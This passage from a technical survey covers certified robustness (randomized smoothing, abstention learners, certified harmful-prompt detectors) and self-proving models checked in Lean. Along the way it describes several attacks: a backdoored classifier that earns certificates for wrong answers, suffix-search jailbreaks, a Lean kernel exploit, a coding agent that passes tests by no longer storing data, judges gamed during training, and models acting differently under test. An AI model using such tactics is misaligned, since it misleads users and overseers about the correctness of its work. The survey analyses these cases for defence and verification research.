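Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which shifts each pixel value independently by a random amount from a bell curve. On a noisy copy of x, f returns the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

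For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Within this distance, an attacker could change one pixel value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps each. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by less than one step. The noise moves each copy a distance of about 194 from x, more than 160 times R.

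The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around x and one around the attacker's altered image. The clouds overlap, which limits how much f's answers can differ between them. The worst case is an f that separates its two answers by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length r, this f still returns the original class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

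where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve to the left of t. In the example, this is 63% at r = 1, 50% at r = 1.16 and 47% at r = 1.2, where g's answer changes.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone are not enough to guarantee a radius larger than R. For any change longer than R, some classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x but gives a different majority after the change. Ruling out this classifier would require knowing more about f.

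Self-correction has no such radius because its queries have the same distribution for every input. Smoothing instead centres its queries on x. With σ = 0.5, the query distributions for two images that are 5 apart overlap by less than one part in a million, so f's accuracy around one image implies almost nothing about its answers around the other.

More noise makes the clouds overlap even when the inputs are further apart, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. They describe smoothing as a reduction from the unsolved problem of robust classification to ordinary supervised learning, which researchers know how to do.

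Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each photograph to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per photograph. Even if the network puts all 100,000 copies in that class, the bound on p_A is 99.993%, which limits R to 3.8σ.

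The remaining 0.1% chance of a false certificate comes from the random noise, so an attacker gains nothing by picking a particular image if the defender draws the noise afterwards. But an attacker can change an image so that the vote is almost tied, and the defender then has to abstain because they can't tell which class is ahead.

### Stable answers can be wrong

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it can't guarantee that the majority answer is right. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same class. Its answers, including the wrong ones, are stable at every radius.

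A defender usually sees only the image received, which an attacker may already have altered. If g gives the same label to every image within distance R of that one, and the attacker moved the original by less than R, then the alteration did not change the label. The label may still be wrong for both the original and the altered image. An attacker who doesn't have to start from a particular image can look for one that g misclassifies.

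Smoothing stops the simplest signature backdoor, because noise scrambles a signature hidden in an image's low-order digits. A dishonest supplier can still arrange for a wrong answer to receive a certificate. Suppose the supplier wants the smoothed classifier g to misclassify a particular photograph x*. With σ = 0.5, practically all noisy copies of x* lie at a distance of 192 to 196 from it, while noisy copies of a photograph 50 away lie about 200 from x*. The supplier can make the base classifier f return the wrong class on every input between 192 and 196 from x*. The noisy copies of x* then all vote for that class, and 100,000 of them certify it to a radius of 1.9. Accuracy on most other photographs doesn't change.

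### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure these methods by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The hardest standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from cleaning the noisy copies before f classifies them, usually with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and produces images unlike those f was trained on. They searched for noise that led to especially misleading images and trained f on those images.

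Noise can also be stronger on some pixels than on others, as in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025). The paper's figures may not be directly comparable with those for even noise.

A 1-Lipschitz network gives a guarantee without added noise, because the distance between two outputs is never larger than the distance between the two inputs. If such a network outputs 0.8, and positive numbers mean "yes", no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can turn the answer into "no". This guarantee is certain and takes only one run of the network, but the restriction makes training harder. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to two billion weights, mainly from operations that preserve distances exactly.

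| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, 2025 | 62% | 58% | 50% | 43% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026, without noise | not reported | 22% | not reported | not reported |

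Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The network without noise correctly classified 41% of unaltered photographs. A version that Hu and colleagues trained for smaller changes correctly classified 57% and had a certified accuracy of 41% at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks still gave the best results for this kind of distance in October 2026, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

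Certified accuracy is itself an average over test images. At a radius of 1, even the best of these methods misclassifies or fails to certify more than a third of photographs, and an attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one of those.

Two recent papers address the practical drawbacks of smoothing:

- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image, because little noise gives high accuracy at small radii and only strong noise allows large ones. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ, so a second smoothed model makes that choice, with its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities add up. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 improved by 17%. The method needs about 60% more computation.
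- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the thousands of noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near x. This was up to 494 times as fast on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid, but sampling from an approximation measures p_A only as well as the approximation matches the network.

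*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies smoothing to a security task. The share of correct answers that survived actual attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious estimate of p_A from only 200 noisy copies. The gap may also be partly due to the attacks being designed against a different model, since stronger attacks might have lowered the share that survived.

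### Training against a specified set of changes

Robust learning aims for answers that are right as well as stable. Let U(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker can turn x into, including x itself. The robust error rate of a hypothesis h is

Pr_{x∼D}[h(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one z in U(x)],

where f is the true labelling rule. Chance picks x and the attacker picks z.

Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved two theorems about this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). The first is that for every U and every class with a finite VC dimension (the measure of complexity from the previous section), some learner can make the robust error rate as small as desired. The number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, according to Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023).

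The other theorem shows that the learner may have to output a function from outside the class. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, every learner that outputs a member of the class fails.

A small version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 300 harmless files, and no allowed change makes any of them harmful. Each function in the class wrongly flags one altered version of each of 100 files, called its weak files. For every choice of 100 files, the class contains a function with those weak files, and no two functions wrongly flag the same altered version. Only 200 of the 300 files ever occur in practice, but the learner doesn't know which.

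After seeing 100 of these 200 files, the learner picks a function whose weak files are all among the 200 it hasn't seen. On average, half of the weak files are real, so the function fails on 50 of the 200 real files, a robust error rate of 25%. But a majority vote of any three functions is never wrong, because at most one of the three flags any given altered file.

In 2020 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed how to build a robust vote using an ordinary PAC learner as a black box. The core of the method is to apply boosting to a longer list, which contains every allowed alteration of every training example, with the original's label. If there are m examples with k alterations each, the boosting formula from the section on learning gives about

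ln(mk)/(2γ²)

calls to the learner, where γ is its advantage over guessing. For a million examples, a thousand alterations each and γ = 0.1, this is about 1,040 calls, compared with 690 without any alterations. They also proved that the number of calls has to grow with the logarithm of k.

The finished vote is right on every alteration of every training example. The proof can extend this to new examples because each call needs only a small sample, so the vote depends on only a small part of the training set. If the vote's robust error rate were high, it would be very unlikely to be right on all the other training examples.

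The booster must know U in advance to build its list, and even a simple U can make the list far too long. If an attacker may raise or lower each of 150,528 pixel values by one step, every photograph has 3^150,528 versions. The formula gives only about 8.3 million calls, but nobody could write down the list. In practice, robust training uses only the few bad alterations that its search finds, so it gives no guarantee against the rest.

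The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the set U. *Lecture 18* of an MIT course (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign. Stickers or a change of lighting change the picture by much more than any small distance bound allows, although people still see a stop sign. But if U contained every possible picture, the attacker could repaint the sign as a yield sign, and no classifier could meet the definition. Nobody has formally defined which pictures still show the same object.

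### Declining to answer

In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Montasser proposed a method that puts no limit on the attacker's changes but lets the learner refuse some inputs.

The learner receives n labelled examples from D and a batch of n inputs without labels. The batch starts out as fresh draws from D, but an attacker who knows the labelled examples may replace any number of inputs with anything at all. The true rule f must belong to a known class with VC dimension d, and the labels must be free of errors. The learner then works as follows:

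1. Find a function h in the class that agrees with all the labelled examples.
2. Look for another function c in the class that also agrees with them but differs from h on at least a fraction ε of the batch, not counting inputs already refused.
3. If there is one, refuse all inputs on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, answer the remaining inputs with h.

Each search needs one call to a program that finds which function in the class makes the fewest errors on a labelled list. The list contains many copies of each labelled example and one copy of each batch input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer.

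Whatever the attacker does, less than a fraction ε of the batch gets a wrong answer. The true rule f is in the class and agrees with all the labelled examples. If h were wrong on a fraction ε or more of the inputs it answers, the search would have found f or another function in the class that agrees with those examples, and the learner would have kept refusing inputs.

The cost is that the learner also refuses some inputs that nobody altered. Two functions that agree on n random examples differ on at most roughly a fraction (d log n)/n of the unaltered inputs. Every round refuses at least a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the refusals of unaltered inputs add up to at most about

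(d log n)/(εn).

If ε is about √(d/n), the rates of wrong answers and unnecessary refusals are both at most about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing these limits tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples, while ordinary PAC learning needs about ten times as many for the same reduction in its error rate.

For halfspaces on 100-bit inputs, the VC dimension d is 101. With 100 million labelled examples, a batch of the same size and ε = 1%, a standard bound limits unnecessary refusals to about 0.5% of the batch, with 99.9% confidence. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least on the order of the number of weights, so even a small network with a million weights would need more than ten billion labelled examples to reach 1%.

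The limit on wrong answers applies to the whole batch. If the limit is 1%, a batch of 100 million inputs can have a million wrong answers, and all of them may be on the attacker's inputs. The limit is useful against an attacker who floods a system with altered inputs, but not against one who needs only a single malicious file to get through.

Gluch and colleagues describe a stricter version that handles one input at a time. It calls the fitting program twice, once with the new input labelled "yes" and once with it labelled "no". If the class contains a function that fits the examples with each label, the learner abstains. If only one label fits, it must be the right one, so the learner never gives a wrong answer.

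How often this version refuses depends on the class. For the rectangles in the first section, it mostly refuses points close to the border, where an attacker would look for errors. But it can refuse far more often for the class of functions that are 0 everywhere except possibly at one secret point, even though the VC dimension of this class is only 1. If all the examples are labeled 0, both labels are still possible for every input outside the sample, so the learner refuses all of those inputs. Gluch and colleagues state that refusals are rare whenever the sample is large compared with the VC dimension, but their proof sketch only limits how often any one pair of functions disagrees. That does not limit refusals here, because a different pair disagrees at each input.

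For malware detection, the condition that the class contains the true rule is the harder one to meet, because no known class of modest VC dimension contains the exact rule separating malicious files from harmless ones.

### Certificates for language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to detecting harmful requests. They estimated upper and lower limits on robustness. Testing gives an upper limit, because a successful attack shows that the defence fails on that request, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

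For the upper limit, they attacked three open language models with 50 harmful requests. The attack searched by computer for 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to add to each request. A response counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

| Type of defence | Safe responses if the attacker can't access the defence | Safe responses if the attacker can run the whole defended system |
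|---|---|---|
| Four defences without randomness, such as filters for odd text | 70–100% | 0–2% |
| Two defences that randomly replace or mask tokens | 86–100% | 80–88% |

Chen and colleagues consider the random defences' much better figures misleading. Random changes make it harder to tell whether a step of the attack helped, so the search can miss additions that would have worked.

For the lower limit, they smoothed a detector, a language model that judges whether a request is harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector and random token replacement as the noise, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. On average, the detector would still flag a harmful request after an attacker replaced any two of its tokens. In a second setting, they added padding after the request and applied the noise to everything except the first ten tokens. The certified radius for a Llama 3 detector was 6.41 tokens,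 but this counts tokens replaced within the padded text, not the length of any text an attacker adds.

For masking, the calculation is short enough to show why the radius is so small. Suppose the defence masks each token with probability β, and the attacker has replaced d tokens. A masked version of the altered request can match a masked version of the original only if all d replaced tokens are masked, which has probability β^d. If the detector's average score on masked versions of the original is p_A, its average score on the altered request is therefore at least

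p_A − (1 − β^d).

With β = 10% and a perfect p_A of 1, this is 10% for one replaced token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. To certify even two tokens, the detector must therefore raise the alarm at a very low average score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so one clearly harmful-looking noisy version in 22,000 is enough to trigger it. They chose this threshold using a set of ordinary prompts, but did not separately estimate how often it would cause false alarms on other ordinary prompts. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the certified radius fell to zero.

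The language models in this study are several generations old. A better detector could raise p_A, but p_A can't exceed 1, so the certificate still couldn't exceed β^d.

Guarantees over small distances also suit text less well than images. Changing every pixel by one brightness step leaves a photograph looking the same, but replacing one or two words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone could replace in each request and be sure it stayed harmful. The average was 2.12, so the certified 2.02 is already close to the most that a certificate should cover. But an attacker can rephrase the whole request, replacing nearly every token while keeping the meaning. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens either.

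## Can a model prove each of its answers instead?

The certificates of the previous section limit how far an attacker can change a model's answer, but they don't show that the answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to send a proof with each answer. The user checks the proof with a separate program, the verifier. The model is still right only on most inputs. The worst-case guarantee comes from the verifier, which almost always rejects a wrong answer, whatever the input and whoever produced the answer. The paper was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

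### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A verifier V receives an input x and a claimed answer y, puts questions to a prover P, and then accepts or rejects. V may flip coins and must be efficient, while P may have unlimited computing power. If F(x) is the correct answer, V must satisfy two conditions for every x:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover with which V accepts F(x) with probability 1.
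- Soundness: if y ≠ F(x), then Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s, whatever prover V talks to.

The number s is the soundness error.

Some verifiers can check an answer without asking the model any questions. For example, V can check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B modulo a prime p by drawing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most 1/p, or about 1% for p = 101. The check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³.

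The permanent has no known short certificates, so V has to check P's claims by asking questions. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to do this in 1990. Suppose P claims a value for the permanent of an n × n matrix modulo p.

1. The permanent is a weighted sum of the permanents of n smaller matrices, each of which lacks the first row and one column. V asks for these n values and checks that they add up to the claim. If the claim is false, at least one of the n values must be false too.
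2. V merges two of these claims, about matrices B and C, into one. It asks P for the polynomial q(t) = per(B + t(C − B)) and checks that q(0) and q(1) match the two claimed values. It then draws a random t and keeps only the claim that the matrix B + t(C − B) has permanent q(t).
3. V repeats step 2 until one claim is left, and then returns to step 1 with the smaller matrix. It can check a 1 × 1 matrix itself.

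If either of the two claims in step 2 is false, P has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check. A wrong polynomial of degree n − 1 agrees with the right one for at most n − 1 values of t, so the merged claim is almost certainly false too. For n = 10, the total chance of an accidental match is at most 285/p, which is below one in three million if p is about a billion. P must not be able to predict t, since it could then send a wrong polynomial that agrees with the right one at t.

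Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP and much more. In general, the honest prover needs an enormous amount of computation. But some efficiently solvable problems, such as those that a computer can split into many parallel parts, also have protocols with an efficient prover and an even faster verifier.

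### What a self-proving model guarantees

A model P is β-self-proving for a verifier V and an input distribution D if

Pr[V accepts P's answer to x] ≥ β,

where the probability covers the draw of x from D and all coin flips.

When V accepts, either P's answer is right or V has wrongly accepted it. The chance that P gives a wrong answer and V accepts it is at most s, so β ≤ Pr[P is right] + s. P is therefore right on at least β − s of inputs, which is 95% when β = 0.96 and s = 0.01. Counting V's error only on the inputs where P is wrong gives a slightly better bound of (β − s)/(1 − s), or 95.96%.

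If an attacker picks x, the model may fail on it every time, however high β is, but V still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%. This holds even if a dishonest supplier has planted a backdoor in the model and knows V's code, because soundness applies to every prover. Unlike the mitigators discussed earlier, V doesn't need inputs to be uniformly random or labels to follow an algebraic pattern.

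An attacker who can try repeatedly may still get a wrong answer past this verifier. With s = 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds can be as high as 63%. If the user requires V to accept in three runs with fresh coin flips, s falls to one in a million.

However, the user may not get a right answer. If an attacker finds inputs that the model can't handle and submits them, V will reject the model's answer each time. In security terms, V protects integrity, because wrong answers almost never get through, but it doesn't protect availability. Together, the model and V behave much like an errorless heuristic, with a rejection in place of "don't know".

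The harm from a rejection depends on what the user does next. If a bank passes rejected cases to clerks, the attacker wastes the clerks' time, which is a serious problem only if there are more cases than they can handle. If the task also has a random self-reduction, as computing discrete logarithms does, the user can restore availability by running the model on disguised versions of x until V accepts.

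### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, the largest number that divides both. The proof consists of two more integers, z₁ and z₂. Given x₁, x₂ and a claimed GCD y, the verifier accepts if y divides both x₁ and x₂ and

z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ = y.

Any number that divides both x₁ and x₂ also divides the left side, and therefore y. So no common divisor is larger than y, and since y is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest one. The verifier uses no randomness, and its soundness error is 0.

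In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and sends −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = −1,012 + 1,014 = 2.

The prover can find −11 and 13 with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 92 = 1 × 78 + 14
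- 78 = 5 × 14 + 8
- 14 = 1 × 8 + 6
- 8 = 1 × 6 + 2
- 6 = 3 × 2

Working backwards, 2 = 8 − 6 = 2 × 8 − 14 = 2 × 78 − 11 × 14 = 13 × 78 − 11 × 92.

If the model answers 4, it fails the division test because 4 doesn't divide 78. If it answers 1, it passes that test, but no integers z₁ and z₂ satisfy 92z₁ + 78z₂ = 1, since the left side is always even.

### Two ways to train the prover

In transcript learning, the trainer first collects transcripts of conversations in which V accepted, for example by running an honest prover. The model then learns to reproduce the prover's side, which begins with the answer. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that most increases the probability of reproducing the whole transcript. V accepts whenever the model reproduces the transcript, so the average probability of doing so is a lower bound on β.

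If running an honest prover takes too long, the trainer can sometimes start from a solution and build a problem to match it. For example, factoring p − 1 is hard for a large prime p, but the trainer can multiply known primes, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may then learn quirks of how the trainer built the problems.

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no transcripts. The model writes its own answers and proofs, the trainer runs V on them, and each training step makes the accepted ones more likely. On average, these steps follow the direction in which β grows fastest. But a model that initially produces one acceptable proof in a million attempts would need about a million attempts before it learned anything, so Amit and colleagues begin with transcript learning.

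They prove that transcript learning reaches an expected β of at least 1 − ε after

N ≥ 4C²B₁²B₂²/ε²

samples. C is the maximum number of tokens in the conversation, so halving the length of the proofs cuts the required number of samples to a quarter. B₁ limits how fast the logarithms of the model's token probabilities can change with its weights. B₂ limits the size of some set of weights that reproduces transcripts with probability at least 1 − ε/2, and the theorem assumes that such weights exist. It also assumes that the probability of reproducing a transcript is a concave function of the weights, meaning that it has no local peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. There is no such theorem yet for verifier feedback. Soundness does not depend on any of this, because if training goes badly, V simply rejects more answers.

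### The experiment

The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 6.3 million weights. Its inputs were pairs of integers between 1 and 10,000, with smaller numbers drawn more often. Amit and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps in batches of 1,024, or about 100 million samples counting repeats. The paper gives the dataset size as about one million samples in one place and about ten million in another. They tested the model on 1,000 new pairs.

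| Training | Correct GCD | Correct GCD with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For the last row, the model learned to write out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof. This helped far more than verifier feedback. Each run took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month. The models also proved more answers than one would expect if they could handle only pairs that need no more steps than the training examples showed.

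On 1,000 pairs, a success rate of 96.0% means the verifier rejected 40 answers. About 14 were wrong, and the other 26 were right but lacked a valid proof. Training for proofs also lowered the share of correct answers by about one percentage point. But the user knows that each of the 960 accepted answers is right, whereas the ordinary model gave two wrong answers in 1,000 and the user could not tell which they were.

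The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but this task doesn't need a neural network, because Euclid's algorithm is fast and always right. Proofs are more useful for tasks where finding an answer is much harder than checking it.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

AI-written mathematics in 2026 uses the same arrangement on a much larger scale. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a component called the kernel checks the proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that a computer has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The AI model is the prover, the kernel is the verifier, and x is the statement to prove. The same verifier works for every statement written in Lean.

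In November 2026 an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, and the computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP followed that month. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the theorem, though running the check took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

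This depends on the kernel having no exploitable errors, and in July 2026 it had one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of integers, and Lean accepted it. The kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. An out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated error. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

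Lean's kernel had shown very few such errors over years of use, but that was an average-case record. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one that searches for flaws in the kernel, and AI models became very good at such searches in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but he still set out to build a checker with a proof of its soundness.

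The result, con-leche, was ready in time for mathematicians to use it on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still contain errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, so that a user can run both versions. A compiler error would then go unnoticed only if it affected both versions in the same way.

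### Programs with proofs

When a model writes software, its answer is a program, and one proof can cover every run of that program. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that a verified program has three parts: a specification of what the program must do, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. An attacker who picks the program's inputs is then attacking a fixed program with a worst-case guarantee, rather than the model. The model's error rate only affects how long the program took to write.

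Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand, which was too expensive for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. All of the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude's proofs concern the same crashes but cover every input below 64 megabytes, of which there are roughly 2^500,000,000.

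OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of errors the tests had missed. One error caused a widely used library for reading XML files to write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs, which attackers can often exploit.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not wrong results.

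Writing a large program together with its proofs is harder than proving facts about existing code. *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on this combined task in 43 multi-module Lean projects. The best agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but it failed to find the facts that modules had to share and did not keep whole projects consistent. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can also speed up existing programs and prove that the faster versions are correct. When an agent fails at such tasks, the user gets no verified program, but does not get a wrong program with a valid proof either.

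### A proof of the wrong statement

A verifier checks the statement it receives, which may differ from what the user had in mind. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers if n is at least 3). The version looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the specification of a sorting program only requires ascending output, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

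In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of these papers, the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Just reading a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The Lean statement of the theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

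Checking the Lean proof also doesn't check the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem, but it means readers can't assume that Lean has checked the steps in the paper.

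Software has the same problem. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if the specification required the database to store data. Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a compression program proven to recover the original file whenever it decompresses a file it compressed. Users care about this property most, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also has it, so one still has to measure how much the files shrink.

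Proofs are getting easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples above support their conclusion. Many security tasks have no formal specification. In malware detection, for example, nobody has defined "malicious" precisely enough for a verifier to check.

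Verification must also take less computation than the task itself, or the user could compute the answer directly. Matrix products and mathematical theorems easily meet this condition. For other tasks, fast verification may require the prover to do far more work than finding the answer would take.

### Judges without soundness

Developers now commonly train language models with a version of verifier feedback, usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". But Paradise observes that the verifiers they use "have rarely been provably sound". Many are sets of tests or other models.

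Suppose a learned judge accepts 1% of a model's wrong answers. This rate is an average over the mistakes the model makes now, and training changes which mistakes it makes. On a question the model can't answer correctly, the only answers that earn a reward are wrong ones that the judge accepts, so training makes those more likely. The judge's error rate on the model's wrong answers can then rise far above 1%. A sound verifier avoids this because its bound s holds for every wrong answer, including those a model learns to give.

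Researchers have also tried training the judge and prover together as players in a game. Paradise explains that the order of moves matters. For proofs without questions, if the judge has to commit to its strategy first, it is complete and sound at any equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee this if the prover commits first or both choose at once. Even when the judge commits first, someone would have to show that training had reached an equilibrium.

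Human judges have no known soundness error either, since a person may accept a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Debates, in which two models defend opposing answers before a human or learned judge, have the same problem unless someone can prove a limit on how often the judge picks the wrong side.

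## What would a reduction for a real security task have to supply?

A random self-reduction makes a model's answers reliable without a verifier, but researchers haven't found such a reduction for the security tasks that people usually give to trained models. The theorems on self-correction and mitigation show what building one would require.

### Seven requirements

Suppose an attacker submits an input x* to a model. To get a reliable answer at x*, the user needs the following:

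1. Every input has a defined correct answer, including the random inputs that the reduction sends to the model.
2. The reduction can replace x* with random inputs from the distribution on which someone measured the model's accuracy.
3. A known rule gives the answer at x* from the answers at those random inputs.
4. The model's error rate is below a threshold that depends on the number of queries.
5. The model is fixed before the random draw and keeps no memory of earlier queries.
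6. The randomness is fresh for every input, and the attacker can't predict it.
7. The user can afford all the calls to the model.

If each query is answered wrongly with probability ε, a trial with k queries goes wrong with probability at most kε. To guarantee that each trial is right at least two thirds of the time, ε must be at most 1/(3k). For 20 queries, this threshold is 1/60, and about 180 labelled tests without an error are enough to confirm with 95% confidence that ε meets it.

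A model that only just meets the threshold is expensive to use. Reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to 1 in 10,000 takes about 166 trials, or 3,320 calls, which costs $33 per input at one cent per call. If the model's error rate is 0.1%, five trials are enough, and the cost falls to $1.

Users who run the model on their own computers can largely meet the fifth and sixth requirements themselves. They can keep one version of it, start a new session for each query and draw the random numbers only after x* arrives. If the supplier runs the model, users have to trust that the model doesn't adapt its answers to earlier queries. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats adaptive programs as a separate problem. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, users can't rely on its measured error rate to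 judge its answers in real use.

The other requirements depend on the task:

| | Modular arithmetic | Near-linear fraud scores | Malware detection | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined correct answer | Yes | Only for payments that took place | No agreed definition | Often depends on context |
| Random inputs from the tested distribution | Yes | No | Only for some disguises | Only for some disguises |
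| Rule for combining answers | Yes | Yes, if the scores really are linear | None known | None known |
| Error rate below the threshold | Yes | Only with very precise predictions | No threshold without a rule | No threshold without a rule |
| Affordable cost | At least one extra call in some cases | Thousands of calls | Unknown | Unknown |

### Modular arithmetic in cryptographic software

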